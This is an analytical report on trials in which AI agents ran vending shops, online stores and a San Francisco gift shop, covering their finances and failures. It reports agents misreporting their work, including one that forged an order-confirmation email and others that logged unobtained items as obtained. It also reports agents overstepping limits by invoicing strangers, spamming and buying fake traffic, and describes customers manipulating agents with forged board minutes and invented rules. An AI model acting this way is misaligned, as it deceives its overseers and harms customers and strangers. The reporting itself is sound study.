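Andon Labs soon installed similar machines at other companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) counts seven machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales by late August, or about $2,000 per machine. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

In one of these shops, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 store credits for $1 each. A customer ordered 1,000 of them, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of the credit he had just bought. This would have left him with about $49,000 to spend without paying anything.

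By its own count, the agent had taken orders that would cost $493,345 to fulfil and bring in $40. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, it wrote to Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders. The company's staff had to approve purchases, so the shop could not really have bought the car. But the agent had agreed to the deal because a customer wanted it, and did the sums only after a person prompted it.

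Some agents also gave false information about their work. Backlund described one that claimed to have placed an order when it hadn't. When Andon Labs asked for proof, the agent sent itself an email that looked like an order confirmation and forwarded it. Andon Labs found that nearly all such fabrications were attempts to please the person asking. An agent's own reports are therefore poor evidence, and someone has to check them against the supplier's records.

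### New models, tools and procedures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a much better business in the second phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The shop also added a second machine in San Francisco and locations in New York and London.

Anthropic gave Claudius customer-management software to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The stock list now showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also compare suppliers with a web browser, set itself reminders, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic still did not let it make payments itself, so that a person would check every purchase.

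Under new instructions, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic considers this one of the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius had often quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Prices went up and delivery times got longer after the change, but both were more realistic. The same check would have prevented the loss on the cubes.

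A second agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. The best-selling custom product was an Anthropic stress ball, with a profit margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Hats with the shop's name on them lost about 50%. Clothius also made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked well partly because it had a clearly separate job.

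The third agent, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the CEO. Because both agents ran on the same model and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same weaknesses, the CEO would miss many of Claudius's mistakes.

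### A better model or a better scaffold?

By the end of 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The Decoder dates the steady weekly profits to October. Anthropic again gives charts without a total, so readers cannot calculate a return on the money invested.

The trial cannot show that structure mattered more than raw intelligence, which is what a subheading in The Decoder's article suggests. Within a few months, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, the instructions, the tools, the number of agents, the products and the locations. They adjusted the system throughout and say there is no clean dividing line between the phases. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

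To separate the effects of the new model and the new tools, the researchers would need at least four kinds of shop running at the same time, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools. If the old model made a profit with the new tools, for example, much of the improvement would be due to the tools. They would also need several shops of each kind, because one office may have more generous customers than another.

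Andon Labs' agents were already using Sonnet 4 in August, and one shop already had a CEO agent, yet none made a meaningful profit. The steady profits began just after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. This timing weakly suggests that the newer model mattered a good deal, but the shop could have gained some of its new tools in the same weeks. The simulations suggest that both contributed. Newer models have earned far more on Vending-Bench with the same scaffold, and in CoffeeBench one model's average income more than doubled when the researchers changed the scaffold.

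### How customers manipulate an agent

The new tools reduced ordinary pricing mistakes but did little against people who made things up. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, one employee claimed to speak for all 164,000 employees of Apple, and Claudius added 164,000 votes to his suggestion. Anthropic and Andon Labs describe several other cases:

| What people did | How the agent responded | What stopped it |
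|---|---|---|
| Claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir" | Announced that Mihir was now the real CEO | The project's overseers took back control |
| Copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee | Agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each | A person had to approve the purchase |
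| Proposed fixing a price now for onions to buy in January | Both agents agreed to the contract | An employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures |
| Reported thefts from the refrigerator | Offered the informant a job as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | An employee said that it had no authority to hire |

A person stopped the agent in all four cases. The onion contract and the job offer show that an agent can break the law without anyone intending it, which matters for the legality condition in Suleyman's 2026 wording of the test.

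Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude usually resisted tricks of one or two messages but always ended up believing a story built up over ten or more. A human shopkeeper can check such a story by looking at a badge or phoning the head office, but Claudius usually had only the text of the conversation, half of which the customer had written.

Ordinary software can prevent some of these losses more reliably than better judgement can. The checkout could reject any price below cost unless the owner approves it, regardless of what anyone argues in a chat. The copied profile worked because Andon Labs' software showed the agent only the user's name. An account number would have shown that the two users were different people.

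### Three weeks in the Wall Street Journal newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees were testing Claudius less often, so Anthropic invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to try it. The three-week trial began in mid-November. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

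The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and a touchscreen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so it relied on people's honesty and a security camera. The journalist Joanna Stern stocked it and recorded its contents. In her account, which To Vima republished, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first week and kept to its rules when only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel. The newspaper then let nearly 70 journalists into the channel.

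The investigative reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", in which everything was free. This was supposed to last one day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero.

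Around the same time, someone talked the agent into approving the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". The agent also approved the purchase of a live fish and several bottles of wine, and it gave everything away. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person also approved the order or the limit did not work. The agent also told a colleague of Stern's that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and she went to look for it.

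After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the CEO agent. For a while, Claudius refused to lower its prices. Long then produced a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff, along with forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the CEO agent's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to the CEO agent, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

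Stern writes that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the time it had given away the PlayStation and the other purchases. She adds that the newspaper returned the console, which may be why the loss in Slashdot's headline is in the hundreds of dollars. She describes the business as bankrupt but does not give a final balance.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window had filled up, which made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and rules. This may partly explain the first collapse, which came after more than 140 messages from one reporter. It explains the forged minutes less well, because even an agent with plenty of room in its context window could not tell who sat on the board. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that organised the test, also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions.

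### The machines at AI companies in 2026

Andon Labs reports much better results at the AI companies. Petersson says in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. A Latent Space host also described the business as profitable by then, and the founders did not disagree.

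Neither source gives financial accounts, and Andon Labs earns its money by working with AI companies, so these claims need some caution. The shop reached six months in roughly September 2025, only weeks after Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents made a meaningful profit. Steady profits from October are compatible with what Petersson said if his six months were approximate.

Newsroom reporters bankrupted a version of the same system, in a test meant to find out what would break, during the same months that Anthropic's shops were making money. Anthropic's employees had also attacked the agent, so customer hostility alone doesn't explain the difference. But many of them also wanted to buy T-shirts and stress balls, the overseers stepped in when an attack succeeded, and the developers had months to correct the instructions.

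By 2026, Claudius was running on a newer Sonnet model. Backlund said in the Latent Space interview that Claudius was better at avoiding prices that were too low, and that the CEO agent now handled new projects while Claudius dealt with daily requests. The agents could also order from Amazon through a browser. Once, the CEO agent told Claudius not to buy an item because the CEO agent would buy it, but Claudius had already begun to pay and saw the message too late.

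Later that year, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which had to obtain supplies for a conference. One editor forged a letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected it. This is some evidence that newer agents are better at resisting forged documents, although it was a single attempt and far less persistent than Long's. Vendo did worse at filling the orders. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several and recorded items as obtained when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and Lichtenberg reports that the goods arrived just in time.

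### From an office shop to an online store

An office shop has customers from the start, and in Project Vend they told the agent what to stock, while an online seller has to guess what strangers want. No competitor in the building served the people who bought the stress balls, so the 40% margin on them is weak evidence of the margin on a product that thousands of people sell on Amazon.

The shop's costs were low too. Petersson said that Anthropic offered the space, and neither company mentions any rent. Anthropic does not say whether it deducted the cost of running the models, the developers' time or the laser machine from the weekly profits. If a shop earns $200 in a good week and an engineer spends three hours that week correcting its instructions, the shop probably loses money after subtracting the engineer's pay.

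Human help would also disqualify these shops under Manifold's strict rule for the $1 million test. In the second phase, people still checked every purchase, stopped an illegal contract and removed a false CEO.

The amounts of money were also small. In one message from 2025, the CEO agent set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and reported $2,649 so far. Even if the business had met that target every quarter, it would have needed almost 17 years to reach $1 million in sales.

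An online store may be easier to run than an office shop in one respect. Most online shops have fixed prices, so an agent could answer questions in a chat without being able to change prices. That would have prevented much of the damage in the newsroom. But the agent would still have to decide on refunds and complaints from strangers. Anthropic's employees were mostly playing, and the newspaper sent its PlayStation back. A fraudster would keep it and could use the same story again.

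## Online stores run by agents: AI Village and other live attempts

Axel Backlund of Andon Labs expected a new online shop to go unnoticed, and live attempts between 2023 and 2026 have mostly proved him right. Agents usually managed to put a store or service online, but hardly anyone bought from it.

HustleGPT, Jackson Fall's $100 experiment with GPT-4 in March 2023, was the first attempt to attract wide attention. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* reports that the project spent $76 on a domain name, web hosting and social media ads on the first day and drew up to $7,700 in donations and investment, but that the business failed. Fall's Twitter following meanwhile grew from under 4,000 to more than 96,000, according to Fortune (2023), so this funding probably came from people who enjoyed the experiment rather than from readers of its website about eco-friendly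 gadgets.

### AI Village's merchandise contest

AI Village is an experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer and web access, pursue a goal while the public watches online. In the summer of 2025, AI Digest, which runs the experiment, told four agents to each open a merchandise store and compete to make the most profit.

AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a page in the project's timeline, dates the contest to days 86 to 105 of the project, which works out as 26 June to 15 July. It lists the length as 31 agent hours. AI Village ran for roughly two hours each weekday, so 31 hours is probably the time each agent had, not the combined total for all four.

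The agents sold through Printful, a print-on-demand company. The seller uploads a design and sets a price. When a customer orders a shirt, Printful prints it, ships it and charges the seller a base cost, so the seller holds no stock, as in MerchantBench. The agents had no money for advertising, so the contest mainly tested whether they could set up a store and find buyers without it.

The day after the contest, its organiser checked the agents' Printful accounts and announced the results, which AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces:

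| Agent | Orders | Orders the agent believed it had | Revenue | Profit | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | about 40 | $564 | $126 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | 0 | $111 | $39 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | $106 | $22 | $5.50 |

The four stores together made $255 from 44 orders. The figures come from Printful's accounts, so they presumably leave out the cost of running the models.

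The Printful accounts show four orders worth $106 for Gemini. AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, a post written by the agent with notes by a human editor, also reports four sales. AI Digest's timeline is wrong that Gemini never listed a product. The editor adds that Gemini's store opened 13 days before the end and that its T-shirt went up with five days left.

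Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the timeline's account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The account also wrongly lists no sales for o3 and 40 orders for Opus. All three errors match what the agents believed, so the account probably repeats their statements. The agents' mistake matters more than the account's, because a seller who thinks nothing has sold, as o3 and Gemini both did, may drop a design that people are buying.

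### Buttons, sizes, squirrels and spam

The agents lost a lot of time on ordinary web pages. Opus spent more than 75 minutes trying to get past a "Create store" button that did nothing, until a viewer pointed out that its store name was too long. Gemini blamed bugs in the browser, the file system and Printful's "Publish" button. According to the human editor, most of these were Gemini's own misclicks and form-filling mistakes, although its terminal did have a real fault at one point. To click a button, an agent has to give the button's pixel coordinates, and Gemini was misusing the tool that looks them up. It emailed the help desk and ignored the reply. On day 100, two staff members diagnosed the problem and restarted its computer.

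Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned a campaign around Japanese culture and emailed influencers, but the messages bounced because it had guessed an address. The Google ad campaign it thought it had set up never started.

Most of the shirts were available in only one size, which must have reduced sales. Printful's form requires the seller to click every size, and the agents had not understood this. Anyone who opened the store as a customer would have quickly seen that sizes were missing, but the mistake came to light only after the contest. One viewer had bought an XS shirt that they couldn't wear because the store offered no other size. Opus then tried to correct one of its shirts and ended up selling it only in 5XL. The agents spent much of the next two days on the problem, and Opus solved it with patient instructions from a viewer.

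Viewers sometimes helped the agents but also misled them. On day 87 they filled the chat with invented market news, claiming that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that goldfish were up 9,872%, and that a presidential decree subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini abandoned its design of a neural network blooming like a flower and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. AI Digest later closed the chat to people to see how the agents competed without advice.

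Gemini probably lost little by choosing the bear. It had no evidence that anyone wanted the neural network either, and the pranksters were at least following the project, which made them more likely than most people to buy. But Gemini accepted a stranger's market figure without looking for a second source. With $100,000 to spend on stock, the same mistake could leave an agent with a warehouse full of unsold goods.

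For marketing, Opus published more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a free publishing site. One headline was about why 47% of orders arrive between 5:42 and 7:51 in the evening. Opus also advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. When o3 went through the checkout, it found no such discount and published an article saying so.

According to the timeline, Opus won because of these articles and one surge of early customers. The sales figures don't show whether the articles helped. Opus also opened its store around day 90, about eight days before o3 did. Its first order was for AI Village stickers, which few people would want unless they were already watching the project. That existing audience explains the 24 orders at least as well as the spammed articles do.

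### Two charity drives

AI Village's fundraising gives better evidence about the audience, because agents attempted the same task in two different years. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first drive, in 2025. Working about two hours a day for 30 days, a changing group of agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, $1,984 in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, setting up the donation page, running a Twitter account, sending a press release and answering questions from the public.

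In 2026, AI Digest ran newer models for a similar number of hours, and they raised $510, about a quarter as much as in 2025. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the main reason is that fewer people followed along, since viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. By 2026 the chat was closed to humans, so viewers could no longer talk to the agents, tease them or help them. An AI fundraiser was also less of a novelty once people were using agents at work.

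The newer agents produced more and better material, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But GPT-5.4 attracted barely 10 followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before. The agents aimed most of their promotion in 2026 at other AI agents, on networks built for them. Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform.

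The agents lacked an audience partly because AI Digest had closed the chat, but they also chose to advertise to readers who had no money to give. A good fundraiser would have noticed within a day or two that the comments brought no donations. So the newer models were better at making things but still poor at judging who might pay. Tekofsky treats the drives as a field experiment and does not conclude that the older models were better fundraisers, which is fair, because the audience, the models, the help from viewers and the novelty all changed between the two drives.

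The comparison also affects how much we can conclude from the store contest. The four stores opened to an audience that already knew the agents by name and could talk to them during the first part of the contest. An unknown store with the same shirts would probably have sold fewer than 44.

### Saul's 24 hours

Saul, the agent from section 1 with $350 and a Mac, took over GutCheck, an existing app about gut health, in July 2026. By Bottleneck Labs' own account, the app had 61 users at the start and 66 a day later.

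Saul began well by taking stock of the app's cash, users and subscriptions, identifying several improvements to the code, and concluding that its time was better spent finding users. It spent the rest of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection and its own limited skill with a browser kept it from posting on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people present new products. Login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. The founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome allowed it to promote the app on the group's forum, but an automated check blocked the post.

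As the deadline approached, Saul paid $99.50 for a campaign with 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app, in effect paying for customers. It also sent many emails to people who had signed up to test early versions. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, from an early offer of $4.99 a year down to nothing. Lowering the price could do little because almost nobody was looking at the app. Saul also did no work for three hours because it hadn't noticed that its browser had used up the computer's memory.

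The five new users may have been testers Saul paid. If so, each cost about $20 and none brought in revenue. *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise*, a French article on the experiment, points out that Bottleneck Labs never explains why the loss in its headline is so much larger than the fall in the balance. The $347.50 difference could be the bill for the model, which would work out to a plausible $1.08 per million input tokens.

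### Seven models and no customers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial from that August. Seven models each received $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account, and a Stripe payment account, and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. This time the agents had to come up with the business themselves.

None of the agents earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) puts the cost of running the models at another $2,833.35, or about $405 per agent. On average, an agent needed a profit larger than its starting capital to cover that cost.

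The agents chose cheap digital services that they could deliver themselves. Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of software projects. Grok 4.5 rewrote CVs and emailed hundreds of job seekers who had posted in a public thread on the forum Hacker News. One complained on the forum about getting around three messages a day. GPT-5.6 Sol, again under the name Saul, offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages and got no reply. Altogether, the agents sent 2,797 emails.

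Two of the agents invoiced strangers for work nobody had ordered. Qwen 3.8 sent 50 of these invoices, worth $12,350, after rationalizing them as a legitimate sales action, and Grok 4.5 sent another $81 worth. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice. If some recipients had paid by mistake, a test that counted only money received would have rewarded the worst conduct in the trial, even though the owner would have faced refunds and perhaps a fraud complaint.

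Bottleneck Labs reports that almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. Meta's Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views for its own CV service and then slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

Qwen 3.8 had one small success when it persuaded a developer to recommend its service publicly in exchange for a free review. He wrote that he had found it useful. This suggests that at least one of the products had value to someone, and that the agents' main difficulty was reaching people who might pay.

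### Fifteen new businesses in December 2026

Andon Labs has since run a trial that comes closer to Suleyman's idea. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written digest from early December, each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money:

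| Developer of the model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The businesses had names like Santa Picked Up, Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, and each had its own website. SnipVote identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's as Claude Fable 5.2, and says that Astra lost the least because it avoided advertising and sales altogether. It also calls Fable the only model with any revenue, but Andon Labs' page shows one sale for a business run by Google's model.

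The model that sold nothing ranks first by profit. That ranking is correct over three days, because keeping the money beats spending it badly. But an agent that never risks money on advertising cannot turn $1,000 into $10,000 either, and Fable at least found 11 people willing to pay. The losses probably exclude the cost of running the models, since $18 would hardly cover running Astra for 77 hours.

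### Barriers on live platforms

Sellers on a live platform must first prove their identity, which none of the simulated shops in section 4 requires. In the AI Village trial, AI Digest gave its agents the organiser's personal details for verification, and Bottleneck Labs supplied the bank and Stripe accounts for its own trial. An agent has no legal identity, so a person or company has to open the account and remains responsible for what happens in it.

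The checks become stricter as a store grows. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act in the United States has required online marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months. Opus, with 24 orders, was far below that threshold. An agent on course for $1 million would reach the threshold early, and a mismatch between the documents and the account could then interrupt sales.

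Platforms also restrict automation itself. eBay's user agreement, as revised in February 2026, forbids automated access without the company's permission and specifically mentions software that places orders without human review. An agent would need that permission to buy goods there for resale. Such terms change often, and an agent may be allowed to manage a seller's listings through official software but not to browse or buy, so whoever runs a trial has to check the current terms for each platform and each kind of action.

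Bot detection hinders the agents at almost every step. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and o3 got stuck on one that asked it to find a toy airplane. During the first charity drive, Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and the Claude agents refused to tick a box that said "I am not a robot", so they could not continue without a person. During the store contest, Reddit's automatic moderator removed o3's posts.

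Saul also had trouble paying for things. It could not get the security code for its virtual card because the bank's service was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits that it had not tested this properly. A second card failed when a login expired. These were set-up faults that a company would fix beforehand if it wanted its agent to succeed, so we can learn little from them about the model's business sense.

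Spam filters, by contrast, mostly worked as intended in these trials. Email services limited or blocked Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 after the agents had written to large numbers of strangers. Bot checks and filters can unfairly stop an honest agent with a good product, as happened when Saul tried to post on the patient forum, where it had permission. But that is a poor excuse for agents that sent thousands of unwanted emails. Human sellers face the same limits on bulk email, so an agent running a shop has to find customers within them.

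### What a customer costs

Without bot checks to stop it, an agent could still pay for ads to attract customers. Whether the ads are profitable depends on the profit per order and the share of visitors who buy.

Opus earned $5.25 per order without any advertising. If we assume that one visitor in 50 buys something, a figure that doesn't come from the trials, Opus could pay up to 10.5 cents per visitor without losing money. Etailment reports that in the seven-model trial, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $58 on advertising services and reached 48 visitors, or about $1.21 per visitor. At that price, the 50 visitors needed for one sale would cost about $60, turning the $5.25 profit into a loss of about $55. The real price was probably higher, because many of the 48 visitors may have been bots. Bottleneck Labs counts only 11 authentic visitors for all seven agents together.

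Free visitors would solve this, but the store would need about 9.5 million visits to make a net profit of $1 million. That assumes a profit of $5.25 per order, which means about 190,000 orders, and one buyer in every 50 visits. A more expensive product would help a lot. At a profit of $50 per order, the agent would need only 20,000 orders if visitors were free, and it would break even if it paid a dollar per visitor.

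Fable's five businesses sold more expensive things. SnipVote gives their revenue as $698, or about $63 per sale. They lost $1,013 in total, so they must have spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale.

All of these trials were much shorter than the few months allowed in Suleyman's instruction. A new website may take weeks to appear in search results, and careful buyers may distrust a store with no reviews, so a lack of sales in three days is weak evidence of how a store would do over three months. But more time would help only an agent that uses it, and most of the agents in the seven-model trial were inactive for much of their 72 hours.

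If Fable had continued at the same rate with $100,000, it would have made about 640 sales and taken in roughly $41,000, less than half of what it spent. It would probably do somewhat better, because some costs, such as setting up the website, occur only once and it could learn which advertisements work. To break even, it would have to cut its spending per sale by 60%, not counting the cost of the model.

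## Andon Market: an agent given $100,000 and a shop

Andon Market is a gift shop in San Francisco that an AI agent called Luna has run since April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, the same sum as in the $1 million test, and told it to make a profit. The shop is on Union Street in Cow Hollow, a wealthy district full of boutiques, so unlike the online stores, it can attract passers-by.

Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times, gives the opening date as 10 April. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), Luna only had to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, and Andon Labs' founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in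 San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, but they plan to switch to better models during the lease and think a profit is feasible eventually.

### How Luna set up the shop

Luna found painters and other contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also applied for a loan, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, hired two shop assistants and wrote a staff handbook. The assistants open the shop, stock the shelves and watch for thieves. Luna sends them instructions on Slack.

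The shop sells candles, books, board games, art prints, snacks and clothing with a smiley-face logo that Luna designed. Some of the printed goods show only the logo's circle. An employee said that many of the products come from Amazon, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Local artists also supply work on consignment, so the shop pays them only after it sells a piece. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes one artist who negotiated with Luna over which works the shop would display and on what terms.

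In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it aimed for an average margin in the mid-30s, as a percentage of the price. It bought a tungsten cube for $162 and priced it at $225, a margin of 28%. In the first office shop, Claudius had sold such cubes at a loss. Luna also resisted haggling better than Claudius did. Axios reports that a customer tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie but got no discount.

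But some of its prices were too high, perhaps partly because it bought from Amazon. Luna charged $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally costs $25. A shop that pays $25 for a book has to charge about $38 to earn a 35% margin. A bookshop that buys the same book from a wholesaler at 40% off pays $15 and earns a 40% margin at the normal price.

Nothing in the shop had a price tag, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for these prices. A reporter whose account appears in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wanted to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

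### Candles, schedules and false promises

Luna kept ordering candles, in every size and scent. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. In April the shop had empty windows and no sign out front, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Passers-by could not tell what the shop sold, which wasted part of the advantage of being on an expensive street.

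Luna also forgot to schedule any staff for the opening day. Later scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days, Spider's Web reports. Each closed day cost about $250 in rent.

Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Andon Labs found Luna had told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop sold no tea. In the Sherwood News interview, a few weeks after the opening, Luna listed tea among its goods and said it sold more units than the cube. Either the shop stocked tea at that point or Luna gave the journalist false information about its own business. Luna also admitted that its voice agent, Wren, had promised to call customers back, which neither agent could do. The interviewer had waited for one of these calls.

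### Agents as employers

Luna made the hiring decisions but did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. One applicant found out only after remarking during an interview that Luna's camera seemed to be off, bzh.life reports. Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

The assistants earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) points out that the women are paid less. There are too few employees for the gap to show whether Luna took their sex into account, but a California employer must be able to justify the gap.

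In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and dismissed the worker only after someone reminded it. SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, adds that the worker had left the shop during shifts and charged snacks to its credit card. By September, etailment counted 27 late arrivals without a warning.

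Employees liked this leniency, and one called Luna a "decent manager" because it was flexible about time off. Petersson also approved of its friendliness but pointed to tests in which more ruthless models earned more. But leniency cannot explain much of the shop's losses. If each of the 27 late arrivals cost the shop half an hour's pay, the total would be about $310.

Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, as Lichtenberg reports, and its own people arrange the pay when Luna cancels a shift. According to Spiegel, cited by etailment, the company had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees paid attention to it. When Sherwood News asked about a pregnant applicant, Luna correctly answered that rejecting her for being pregnant would be illegal, but drawing up a legal schedule requires it to consider the law without being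 asked.

### Where the financial figures come from

Luna's own statements contain few figures. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the thirteenth day, Luna wrote that revenue was growing but gave no amount. Luna told Sherwood News that cash flow was "tight but manageable".

The first financial totals came from reporters. In late April, Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put Luna's spending at about $13,000, while bzh.life reported the same amount as a loss. A shop that spends $13,000 may lose less than that, because it can still have unsold stock or recover some of the money through sales.

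The latest figures date from September 2026. Citing the German outlets t3n and Spiegel, etailment reports that a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left after five months, and that the shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about as much on running the model. SFGate's reporter also gives a balance of $60,000 and describes monitors in the shop that show its sales to the dollar, so the figures probably come from Andon Labs' own system. But SFGate describes revenue as "lagging far behind" the cost of the model, while in the German figures the two are roughly equal. No audited accounts are available to resolve the discrepancy.

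### What the shop would have to sell

The shop's monthly gross profit, its sales minus the cost of the goods sold, has to cover at least the rent and the staff:

| Monthly cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $7,500 | Reported lease |
| Wages | $7,970 | Two people, 40 hours a week each, at $23 an hour |
| Payroll taxes | $800 | Assumed to be 10% of wages |
| Gross profit needed | $16,270 | |

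At a 35% margin, Luna needs sales of about $46,500 a month. The shop took in $20,000 in five months, or $4,000 a month, so sales would have to rise almost twelvefold. At that margin, those sales would yield about $1,400 a month in gross profit, less than a tenth of what the shop needs. Including $4,000 a month for the model raises the required sales to about $57,900.

To cover rent and staff, the shop would have to sell about 55 of its $28 mugs a day, or seven every hour it is open. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that two customers had come in during the first hour or so of his shift. Neither bought anything, but both took free pins and stickers.

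Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life. If this means gross profit, it comes to about $15,200 a month, close to the estimate above. If it means sales, Luna's figure was far too low, because $15,200 in sales would leave about $5,300 after paying for the goods, less than the rent.

### Who pays the rent, and who decides

Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on its goods covers the rent. The store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years, so that the AI could learn without pressure to make a profit.

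The balance supports Johnson, at least in part. If the $20,000 in revenue went into the account and about $60,000 remained, Luna spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent for that period comes to $37,500. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week, and staffing those hours with one assistant would cost about $27,900 in wages over the same period. Rent and wages together exceed $65,000, not counting stock, so the account cannot have paid all of them.

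Andon Labs most likely pays the difference. It is a separate company, not an arm of Anthropic as Axios says, and etailment reports that it has to pay Anthropic to use Claude. The published balance therefore understates the shop's losses. Counting the costs in the table, the model's $20,000 and about $13,000 for the goods sold, the estimated loss over five months is about $94,000, more than twice the fall in the balance. This excludes the renovation and any stock that never sells.

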